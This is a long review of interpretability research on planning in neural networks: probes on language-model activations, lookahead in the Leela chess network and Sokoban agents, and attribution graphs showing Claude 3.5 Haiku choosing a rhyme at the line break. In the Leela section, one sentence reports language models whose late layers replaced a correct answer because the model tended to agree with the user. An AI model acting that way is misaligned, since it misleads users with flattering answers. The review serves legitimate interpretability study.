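Dong and colleagues also applied the animal and answer-confidence probes throughout the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, then token-by-token writing, then a clearer plan as the model approaches the animal or answer. The final rise could occur without a plan, because by then the model has written most of the context that leads to the animal. The dip in the middle may not mean that the model lost its plan, because it could have stored its choice at the end of the prompt and read it from there through attention at any time, without copying it to every token in between.

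When asked to estimate the length of their answers before writing them, the base models gave estimates that had almost no correlation with the actual lengths. The tuned models did only slightly better, and both did far worse than the probes. The activations therefore contain information about length that is missing from the models' estimates. This doesn't show that the information affects how much the models write.

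### Is the information about the response or about the prompt?

Many of these properties are partly predictable from the prompt. A person could guess that a question about why oceans matter will get a longer answer than one about the capital of France, or that a maths problem with three quantities will take about three steps. A probe for response length might therefore be detecting the type of question. Similarly, a probe for answer confidence, which actually measures whether the answer was correct, could learn to recognise hard questions. It would then predict errors before the model had worked out any answer, and would probably succeed at nearly every layer, as Dong and colleagues found.

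The problem can be stated more exactly. Let x be the prompt, h the activation at its last token, and a some property of the response. I(h; a) is the mutual information between h and a, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Because h is computed from x, it can't contain more information about a than the prompt does:

I(h; a) ≤ I(x; a).

When the model always picks its most likely token, the prompt determines the whole response, including any property of it that a probe might predict. A probe can therefore show only that the network has made some of this information easy to extract. The success of small probes supports this, but showing it requires a comparison with how easily the same information can be extracted from the prompt's text. Dong and colleagues compare their classifiers with random guessing, which does not test this.

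Their dataset raises a smaller doubt. To get more examples, they added responses cut off several tokens before the animal, the answer or the end of the text. If the reported scores include those examples, some of the probes' success comes from words the model had already written.

Dong and colleagues argue that the gradual emergence of the properties through the layers points to learned computation rather than simple statistical correlations. This is a reasonable argument that the probes detect more than individual words of the prompt. It is less persuasive as an argument that they detect more than the model's understanding of the prompt, which also develops over many layers. The paper leaves the causal question to future research, including whether the representations influence the response at all.

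### Changing the activation without changing the animal

Hanna and Ameisen tested this on the animal task, in the patching experiment described earlier. Replacing the activations from which a probe could predict the animal with those from another prompt rarely produced that prompt's animal.

They probed the Qwen-3 models as well as Llama-3 8B. Within the Qwen-3 family, predictability did not rise steadily with size. The versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters had F1 scores near 0.6, while the others, including the 14-billion-parameter version, scored below 0.5.

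The patching replaced the activations at every layer, so it would have overwritten any choice of animal stored at that token. Even so, the animal changed, whether to the other prompt's animal or to a different one, in fewer than 30% of cases for every model. The patch affected Llama-3 8B, the only model in the test that Dong and colleagues also studied, more than it affected the others.

Hanna and Ameisen add that the words before the animal show little sign of being chosen to fit it. In one example, the model continued a story about polishing a car with "a small, curious fox". "Small" and "curious" could describe many animals, not just a fox. This counts against backward planning, though the model could still have settled on a fox without adjusting the words before it.

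The two sets of results are compatible if the model chooses the animal late, based on the story. If a story takes place by a pond, the activation at the end of the prompt would contain information about the pond, and a probe could use it to predict that the animal will be a frog. Replacing that activation would have little effect, because the model could still use the earlier mention of the pond when it names the animal. The probe would then be detecting the pond, which influences both the activation and the later choice of animal.

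This is not the only explanation, since a plan spread over several tokens could also remain after the patch. Hanna and Ameisen tested only one of the six properties. Response length or a multiple-choice answer could behave differently, and the evidence for those is still correlational. For the animals, however, the patching result is better evidence than the probe score.

### A control on ordinary text

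In the tasks described so far, the response usually depends strongly on something in the prompt. Ma and Rui tested ordinary text as a control for their work on couplets. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile and recorded the activations. For each layer, they trained linear probes on 1,000 of the passages to predict the token that the model would write k tokens later, then tested them on the other 200. They counted a prediction as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five guesses.

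Accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At eight tokens, it was no better than a unigram baseline, which always guesses the most frequent tokens, at any layer of the three models. But on couplets, a probe at the line break did far better, even though the rhyme word came eight tokens later on average. Ma and Rui conclude that representations of later words depend on the task and are not a general property of a model's activations.

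This is evidence against the idea that a model usually works out its upcoming text in advance, at least word for word. If it did, some of those words should have been predictable eight tokens ahead. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, information about later text from an artificial grammar also declined with distance. *Future Lens* does not contradict this, since Pal and colleagues looked no more than four tokens ahead and only at places where GPT-J's next token was correct.

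The control could have missed weak information about later words because it had little training data. A linear probe that scores the whole vocabulary has hundreds of millions of parameters in models of this size. The 200 test passages contained about 21,000 tokens, so the 1,000 training passages probably contained only about 100,000. The probe also had to predict the exact token, so the control did not test for more general information, such as whether the next sentence would be about shipping or the argument was about to change direction. *ParaScopes* suggests that models do represent this sort of information, at least for the paragraph they are about to write.

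The two findings can both be true, because a model may roughly represent the subject of a paragraph at its start and still choose most of the words only when it reaches them. People who cite Dong and colleagues' result as proof that language models plan their whole answers tend to miss this distinction. A model can represent the approximate length of an answer without having chosen any of its sentences.

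### What probes can establish on their own

A probe that beats a strong baseline shows that an activation contains easily extracted information about later text, but this alone doesn't show that the model uses that information. The same limit applies when researchers probe a chess network for its later moves, or a language model for its answer before it writes out its reasoning.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another method may still find the information. In *Future Lens*, for example, the trained prompt recovered far more from the same activations than the linear models did.

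Some uses of probes don't depend on whether the model plans. Dong and colleagues suggest using them to predict response length, which would help allocate computing resources, and to detect likely errors early enough to stop the model or have it look something up. A probe that recognises hard questions would be as useful for this as one that detects a plan. Either would have to keep working on new kinds of prompt, though, and Dong and colleagues' probes lost accuracy when tested on a different dataset for the same task.

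## Does a chess-playing transformer look ahead before it moves?

Testing what information a network uses is easier in chess than in prose. In many chess positions, only one move wins and the opponent's replies are forced, so researchers know in advance which later moves a network should represent if it looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used such positions to study Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program built around a transformer.

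### One pass, one move

Leela normally combines its network with a tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Some studies, such as *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), examine the two together. Because the search itself looks ahead, Jenner and colleagues switched it off and studied only the policy network, which takes in one board and gives a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass.

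The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, with its own activation at every layer. Unlike the tokens in a language model, every square can attend to every other square. To score a move, the network uses only the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square).

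Leela starts again with each new board after the opponent replies and stores nothing from its previous pass. Hanna and Ameisen's forward condition requires an early representation of a later move to cause the model to play that move when the time comes. Leela's representation cannot do this because it can only affect the current move, so the chess experiments are relevant only to backward planning.

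Estimates of the network's strength without search vary. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela network and reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran the network itself on Lichess and measured ratings between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit. Both estimates are far above the ratings of most amateurs.

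### What the network learned to imitate

Leela's developers trained this network on games that an earlier version had played with search. For each position, the search visits some moves more often than others, and the share of visits becomes the training target. If N(m) is the number of visits to move m, the target is π(m) = N(m) / ΣN, and training minimises

−Σ π(m) log p(m),

where p(m) is the probability the network gives to the move. If the search spent 700 of its 800 visits on a knight move, for example, the network would have to learn to give that move a probability of 0.875.

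The training targets therefore already contain the results of looking ahead. A sacrifice that pays off two moves later gets many visits because the search found the payoff, and a network that evaluated only how the board looks now would be penalised for missing it. Jenner and colleagues describe the lookahead as learned "in the wild", meaning that nobody trained the network to demonstrate it. That is fair, but the training objective did reward the network for taking future moves into account.

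However, the developers did not give the network a method for matching the search. The target gives a number for each currently available move but omits the line of play that justified it, so the network could have learned any shortcuts that worked. Only experiments on its activations can show whether it represents later moves at all.

### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a listed best line for both sides. They count each side's turn as one move, so the opponent's reply is the second move in a line and the follow-up is the third. To find positions where simple rules of thumb would fail, they used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters.

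| Condition for keeping a puzzle | Reason |
|---|---|
| The weak network gives each of the player's moves at most 10% | The puzzle is hard to solve by rules of thumb |
| Leela gives each of the player's moves at least 50% | Leela can solve it, so it may represent the best line |
| The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | The reply is obvious, so the follow-up is predictable |

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the total.

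The weak network also helped to prepare the patching experiments. For each puzzle, a program tried hundreds of small changes to the board, such as adding or removing a pawn. It kept a change only if Leela no longer chose the winning move but the weak network's rating of that move barely changed. These changes affect the winning move in ways that a shallow reading of the board would miss.

### A knight sacrifice, layer by layer

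In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The first move gives up a knight, so a player has to take the rook move into account to see why it wins.

The altered version of this board differs only on the square h6. Jenner and colleagues copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the knight move fell. In an early layer, it fell most when they patched h6. In the middle layers, it fell most when they patched h4, where the rook would land two moves later, and in the late layers, g6, where the knight lands now. The two boards are identical at h4, so the network must have brought information there.

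The same pattern held across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the follow-up move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the 61 squares that remain after excluding that square, the altered square and the present move's target lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that move this information. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head has its own weights for how much information moves from one square to another. Of the 360 heads, one in layer 12, called L12H12, had by far the largest effect when patched. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight was for moving information from the follow-up's target square to the present move's target square. In the knight puzzle, that is from h4 to g6.

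They then set this one weight to zero and left the head's other 4,095 weights alone. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The single weight had a large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, but in most puzzles removing it mattered less. Other heads may carry the same information.

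Other heads seem to work out what a later move would lead to. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the heads for the piece that makes the follow-up move, they blocked every square except that move's starting square from reading its target square. In the knight puzzle, this would hide what a rook on h4 attacks without hiding the rook move itself. Across puzzles with longer lines, the block lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Applying the block to heads for other pieces, or to a random square, had little effect.

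The last experiment trained a probe to find the follow-up move. Its form copies the way L12H12 compares squares:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c).

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the current move and the follow-up move, h is the activation at a square, and U, V and c are learned. Given that the knight goes to g6, the probe scores all 64 squares and should choose h4. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece comes from. After layer 12, the first probe picked the right target square in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on. The same probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters was right in 15%, so most of the probe's accuracy came from what Leela had learned in training.

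The interventions make this stronger evidence than a probe score alone, because they show that the network depends on the squares where the probe finds its information.

### What the selection does to the result

The puzzles Jenner and colleagues used are the small share of positions in which lookahead is most likely to help, and Leela solves all of them. Ordinary positions often have several reasonable moves and no forced line, so the results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it always does.

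The filters also changed the kind of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's current move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece, compared with 47% before filtering. All the effects were weaker in the remaining 17%. For L12H12, the result reversed in these puzzles, and removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the single one, so the head may be specialized for sacrifices.

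None of this makes the result circular, because no filter selected puzzles based on what happened inside the network. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles by hand and did not tune them on any results about the network's internals. They found lookahead in the puzzles where it was most likely to appear, which is enough to show that a network can learn it.

The results might also reflect memorised patterns. A network that had seen thousands of sacrifices followed by a rook check might associate that pattern with particular squares. Patching those squares would then hurt its performance even if it had not worked out the consequences of the move. The experiments on the piece heads count against the simplest version of this explanation, because they interfere with how a piece on its new square affects the rest of the board, but they don't exclude more flexible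 pattern matching.

### Further down the line, and down two lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves of the line. The paper's claim that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead" is easy to misread, because the count includes both sides' moves and starts with the move the network is choosing. The seventh move is the player's fourth and comes six turns after the one being chosen.

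The evidence for lookahead is weaker for moves further ahead. Patching the target square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect on the current move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of the network's lookahead.

He also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the follow-up lands elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. When the reply lands on a different square from the present move, no single head stood out in the three-move puzzles. L12H12 was also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 was more important in lines that do not.

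L12H12 appears to respond to this pattern of captures wherever it occurs in the line, whether at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This is some evidence that the network has not just memorised the first moves of particular combinations, since it seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances. But Cruz says he cannot tell whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

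Jenner and colleagues had followed a single line of play and left open whether Leela compares several. To test this, Cruz searched about 4 million puzzles and found only 609 positions where the network gave each of two moves a probability of at least 30% and the continuations were clear and separate. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, so both lines must influence the decision.

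This does not show that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one line raises the probability of the other. Two independent calculations, each ending in a score, would produce the same result. The groups were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea of separate calculations in BT4, a later and stronger Leela network. The researchers replaced both its MLPs and its attention with auxiliary networks made of interpretable features, then suppressed features one at a time to see which affected each candidate move. They report that the pathways behind different candidates run largely in parallel. The network's final scores decide between candidates, but Bush and colleagues' definition of planning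 also requires a network to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. The parallel pathways could do this for each move without comparing one line with another.

### Finding the right move and playing another

In the position that Lin and colleagues study most closely, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Its pathway for the queen move included relevant facts, such as the bishop on d3 that supports the attack. They attribute the move's low probability to defensive features that carried too much weight. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied.

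The logit lens passes the activations after a given layer directly to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers. This shows which move the network would prefer if its computation stopped there. In a tournament between these truncated versions, the rating barely rose from layer 5 (993) to layer 10 (1,082), then climbed to 2,268 for the complete network.

In some puzzles, though, an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the full network chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of the earlier study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Leela also outputs an estimate of the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct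 move than after the move the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probe experiments in these positions to test whether the lookahead fails there, and got similar patterns to those in solved puzzles. The probe found the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The lookahead was making the winning move more likely, but not by enough for the network to choose it.

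In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention, and the final MLP displaced it. Sandmann and colleagues also measured how each layer's preferred moves would change quantities such as the safety of the player's own king. Early and middle layers leaned towards attack, while late layers gave more weight to safety.

To steer the network away from this preference, they used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to compute a direction in the activations that corresponds to reducing the opponent's threats. They then subtracted this direction at layer 13. The network now solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, far more than with random directions.

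Steering against caution also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that the network had not solved at any layer. The logit lens found no suppressed answer in those puzzles for steering to uncover. Steering towards aggression helps with puzzles anyway, because they so often reward sacrifices. Some of the 71.7% may come from this general effect, so the figure is better evidence that caution blocks these solutions than that steering restores the lookahead's influence on the move.

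Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training objective itself favored the wrong moves. They ran the training search on each forgotten puzzle, and on average 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move. The resulting targets would have trained the network to play correctly, but positions like these probably never came up in training, and the network's tendency toward safe play carried over from the positions that did. The full engine finds the solutions with enough search, so Leela mostly avoids the mistake in normal play.

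These results show that the network can compute a plan without acting on it. In a forgotten puzzle, the network represents the winning line, and that representation raises the probability of the first move, but other influences determine which move it plays. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition this would not count as planning, because the network never produces the move that leads up to the goal. Someone who looked only at the output would also conclude that the network had missed the combination.

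A plan read from a model's activations may not predict what the model does, and a wrong answer does not show that the model failed to work out the right one. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar reports in language models, where late layers replaced a correct answer readable from the middle layers, for instance because the model tended to agree with the user. But those cases concern answers, not plans. The team's own causal tests cover one chess network, although they found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too.

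### Sokoban agents without a searching teacher

Leela's training targets came from search, but the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied learned only from rewards for solving levels, so its lookahead cannot be a compressed copy of a search program's results. It is also not a transformer. It passes its activations through the same layers several times before each step and carries them over to the next. To test whether the network's plans control its behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and added probe directions that marked the long one as the plan. When they did this at the final layer, the agent took the longer route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along a longer route in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% with random directions. Making the agent wait five steps before moving made its decoded plans more accurate, as expected if it keeps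 searching while it has time. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Particular groups of units store the direction in which a box will leave each square, and learned weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase its last steps, which allows another route to replace it. Clearing the stored values of these units between steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other units. This is closer to search in the ordinary sense than anything researchers have shown in Leela.

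### From the board to language

The chess experiments show that a transformer can represent a later move and use it to choose the present one within a single forward pass. Language models have the same basic parts, and many have more layers than Leela's 15, so nothing in the architecture rules out the same kind of computation on words. Jenner and colleagues caution that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models, and several features of chess make lookahead more useful and easier to detect than it would be in language.

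Because chess has fixed rules, a rook on h4 attacks the same squares in every game when the other pieces are in the same places. The network can therefore devote whole attention heads to how rooks move and reuse them for moves that have not happened yet. Language has no comparable rule for what must follow each word. Rhyme and grammar come closest, since a word either rhymes with "grab it" or does not, which is a good reason to look for planning there first.

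The selected puzzles also have a single best line. The probe could reach 92% only because the position nearly determined the follow-up and the reply in between was obvious. A couplet, by contrast, can correctly end in "rabbit" or "habit", so a probe on a language model has to predict what that model will write rather than a single correct answer. This makes a low score harder to interpret.

Finally, Leela's input includes the whole board. The square where a rook will land two moves later already has its own activation in every layer, so Jenner and colleagues could guess that the network would store information about the move there. In a language model, the position of a rhyme word does not exist until the model has written the rest of the line. Any plan has to be stored at an earlier token, such as the line break, and researchers have to find out which one. A language model has one advantage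 over Leela, which is that its activations at that token remain available to every later pass. It can therefore follow a plan over many words, whereas Leela has to work out the rook move again after Black takes the knight.

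## Does Claude 3.5 Haiku choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

The best-known evidence that a language model stores a plan at an earlier token comes from a couplet about a carrot. Claude 3.5 Haiku read a first line ending in "grab it" and, taking the most likely token at each step, ended the second with "a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, with one group of features favouring words that rhyme, another favouring words that suit the story, and the two combining at the last position to make "rabbit" the most likely word.

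*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku had active features for "rabbit" at the line break, before it began the second line of a couplet. When the researchers changed those features, the model wrote a different line. The diagram used to find the features approximates the model in several steps, so the method needs explaining first.

### A readable substitute for part of the network

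Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method in a companion paper. An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP of one layer. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activation at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₙ is the activation at layer n, the features there take the values

aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ),

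where Eₙ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The estimate of the MLP's output at layer n adds up what the features of all layers so far contribute, through further learned matrices D:

ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ.

Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷₙ and the MLP's real output, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it roughly tracks the number of active features. A larger penalty makes the result easier to interpret but less accurate.

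The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so by that measure it missed about a fifth of what the MLPs compute.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder and keeping the original attention gives a replacement model, whose errors accumulate from layer to layer. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was relatively hard because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.

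To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model further. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's output as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention weights at the values the real model used. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features produce the output in the same way as the real network.

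### The attribution graph

With these parts frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is how active the source is and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection between them. The effects flowing into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes its threshold.

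An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the nodes that influence the output least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group those with similar roles.

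In the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate features for saying "Austin". Other arrows go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

The graphs leave out two things that matter for the poem. The first is why attention moves information from one token rather than another. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how attention located the word that had followed the first "Aunt". Likewise, a graph of the couplet can show that information moved from the line break to the end of the next line, but not why attention moved it.

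Cross-layer features also shorten the chains of computation shown in a graph. In one comparison, transcoders trained on single layers produced a seven-step path, all through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged these steps into features at the first layer and left out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The real route from "grab it" to "rabbit" may therefore have more steps than the graph shows.

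### Checks on the real model

To test a graph, Lindsey and colleagues change the strength of a group of features, calculate the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers, and insert those outputs into the real Claude 3.5 Haiku. To suppress a group, they usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, while the features for naming a capital barely changed, as expected from the graph. They fixed the feature labels and groups before measuring any effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

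Some of this checking is weaker than it looks because the procedure holds the MLP outputs fixed within the chosen layers, so any effect on other features in those layers automatically matches the graph. Only effects in later layers can contradict it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the effect on the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention weights at their original values during interventions, and usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

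In general tests of the method, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the substitute model and the real model responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The graphs are thus a better guide to which features affect which than to how strongly.

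### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues built the main graph by tracing back from the word "rabbit". The path starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activate others for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et", which activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. Several words later, at the last position, these features strengthen others for saying "rabbit", which raise the probability of that token. Other groups of features promote parts of the sound, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

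The "habit" feature is stronger evidence of planning than the "rabbit" feature. "Rabbit" might be active only because the first line mentions a carrot, but carrots have nothing to do with habits. "Habit" most likely appears because it rhymes, so the model had apparently begun to pick endings by sound before it wrote any of the new line.

These features are not specific to planning, as in the models Hanna and Ameisen studied. A "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues found in another poem is active on the word "green" and its misspellings in many kinds of text. A word counts as planned if its feature is active at a line break, where the text does not contain the word, and affects what the model writes next.

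Lindsey and colleagues often saw Claude 3.5 Haiku store important information on line breaks and punctuation outside poetry too. For example, features for harmful requests often become active on the line breaks between the user's message and the model's answer.

Just before "rabbit" at the end of the line, one late feature counteracts the others by lowering the probability of that token, although it raises the probability of the fragments "ra" and "bit". The graph for Dallas contains a similar feature that lowers the probability of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure.

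### Changing the planned word

A path in a graph could be an artefact of the substitute model, so most of the evidence comes from the interventions. At the line break, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound, and injected features for other words and sounds. These changes strongly affected the model's choice of final word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit", the other candidate.

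They then varied where they intervened. At one token after another, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, injected the "green" feature, and measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. Suppression could hardly have done much elsewhere, because the two rhyme features are active only at the line break, so the injection of "green" is the test of the other positions. If the model improvised, steering should have the most effect just before the rhyme, where the model would choose the word.

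The researchers also tested whether the planned word shaped the words before it. They traced a second graph back from "like", in the middle of the line, and found the same "rabbit" features. These promoted features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a", probably because the line begins "His hunger was" and a simile allows it to end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model switched to a transition that suited "habit".

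The couplet therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The evidence for backward planning is more detailed than the evidence from most other tasks, but the detailed evidence comes from one word in one couplet.

Lindsey and colleagues repeated the interventions at the line break and had the model write the whole second line again. They estimated the probability of each final word from 500 samples per experiment. The model restructured the sentence to fit the new ending instead of only swapping the last word.

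The last experiment is the only one to cover a random sample of poems. The researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" into 25 of them, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "night". It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected, and described the path of "a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was injected.

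These lines more or less make sense, but they no longer rhyme. Either the model does not check the rhyme again at the end of the line, or the check is too weak to override a word already in place. This supports the claim that the model chooses its rhyme at the line break.

One of the lines listed as a success ends in "a timid hare" rather than "rabbit". The scoring may have allowed near-synonyms, or the list may contain an error. The ending also suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

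The 70% figure probably comes from 50 attempts, with two words tried in each of 25 poems. If so, chance alone could move it by about 12 points either way. Lindsey and colleagues give no baseline, but few of these poems would have ended a line in "rabbit" or "green" without intervention, so the effect is clearly large.

### Poems without a visible plan

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have no feature for the planned word, or that the model may not always plan.

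The method cannot easily separate these explanations, because a missing feature is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a concept. The transcoder fails to reproduce a fifth of the MLPs' computation, and it tends to split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all twelve. The model might represent the same planned word with slightly different features in different poems, or with several weak ones.

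Injection worked in 70% of cases, but only about half of the poems showed a planned word to begin with. Unless the random sample was unusual, some of the successes must have come from poems in which the researchers would have found no plan. The 70% success rate therefore shows that the model can write towards a word placed at the line break, but it doesn't measure how often the model places one there itself. The figure of about half is a better estimate of that, though it could be too low or too high because it depends on which poems the researchers examined.

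"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its case studies as existence proofs and as a biased sample, shaped by what its tools can detect. The couplet shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some rhymes, but it is not evidence that the model always does, or that Claude models in general do.

### How hard the researchers had to push

Injected features often have to be much stronger than they naturally are, which makes unnatural behaviour more likely. In another experiment in the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues made the model give a synonym of "small" when the prompt asked for its opposite. They injected the synonym features at six times their usual strength, though the output switched at about four times.

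In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) points out that Anthropic's paper reports neither the steering strength used on the couplet nor a baseline, and that its test of different positions relies on one hand-picked feature. He tried the same kind of intervention on small open models and found that the results depended heavily on such choices. The best strength varied from 1 to 25 across models and transcoders. In one case, injecting a different feature raised the target word's probability 33,860-fold instead of 3.5-fold.

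This criticism weakens the position test most, because that test used one "green" feature in one poem. It matters less for the test on 25 poems, which used two features and many first lines. That test also measured the word the model actually wrote, so a tiny probability could not be mistaken for a large effect.

Jacopin also questions what the position test can show, even if it is accurate. In his models, interventions with random features also tended to work at a single position, the last token of the prompt, so a sharp peak at one token may only mark where any intervention has the most influence on the output. He concludes that the peak itself is weak evidence of planning and that its location matters more. In his experiments the peak was right next to the rhyme, as expected of a model that improvises, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku it was at the line break, several words earlier.

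Jacopin also injected words at the line break and let his models write the whole line. The injected word usually appeared first in the line, and the rhyme did not change. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead wrote a line that ended with the injected word. If the injection had only made "green" more likely as the next word, Haiku would have written "green" immediately, so that cannot explain the result. Jacopin treats his findings as a limit on how far the Haiku result generalises, not as a refutation of it.

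Outside researchers also cannot repeat the experiment directly, because Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku or the 30-million-feature transcoder. Jacopin notes that nobody outside the company has checked the experiment from start to finish. Other researchers can rebuild the method on open models, but if they find no plan there, it will be hard to tell whether the original result was mistaken or the models simply differ.

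### Is "planning" the right word?

Some readers objected to the term "planning" as soon as the work appeared. One objection is that a transformer keeps no memory after it outputs a token, so it has nowhere to store a plan. On this view, calling the couplet planned is like saying that a computer program plans ahead whenever it has more instructions to run. The premise is wrong, because attention can still reach the activations at the line break. The comparison also overlooks that the representation of "rabbit" affected the choice of the earlier word "like", whereas a program's later instructions do not usually affect earlier ones.

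Other readers thought the result was obvious. In a discussion of Anthropic's announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one commenter was shocked that the researchers had expected anything else, given how well models have written poetry since GPT-2. Someone replying for the team said they had not doubted planning in general, but they had several hypotheses about how the model writes poems, and this one had not stood out until they saw the evidence.

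The quality of the poems is weak support for the commenter's argument, because a model that improvises can also rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often rhymed when completing couplets but did little planning to do so.

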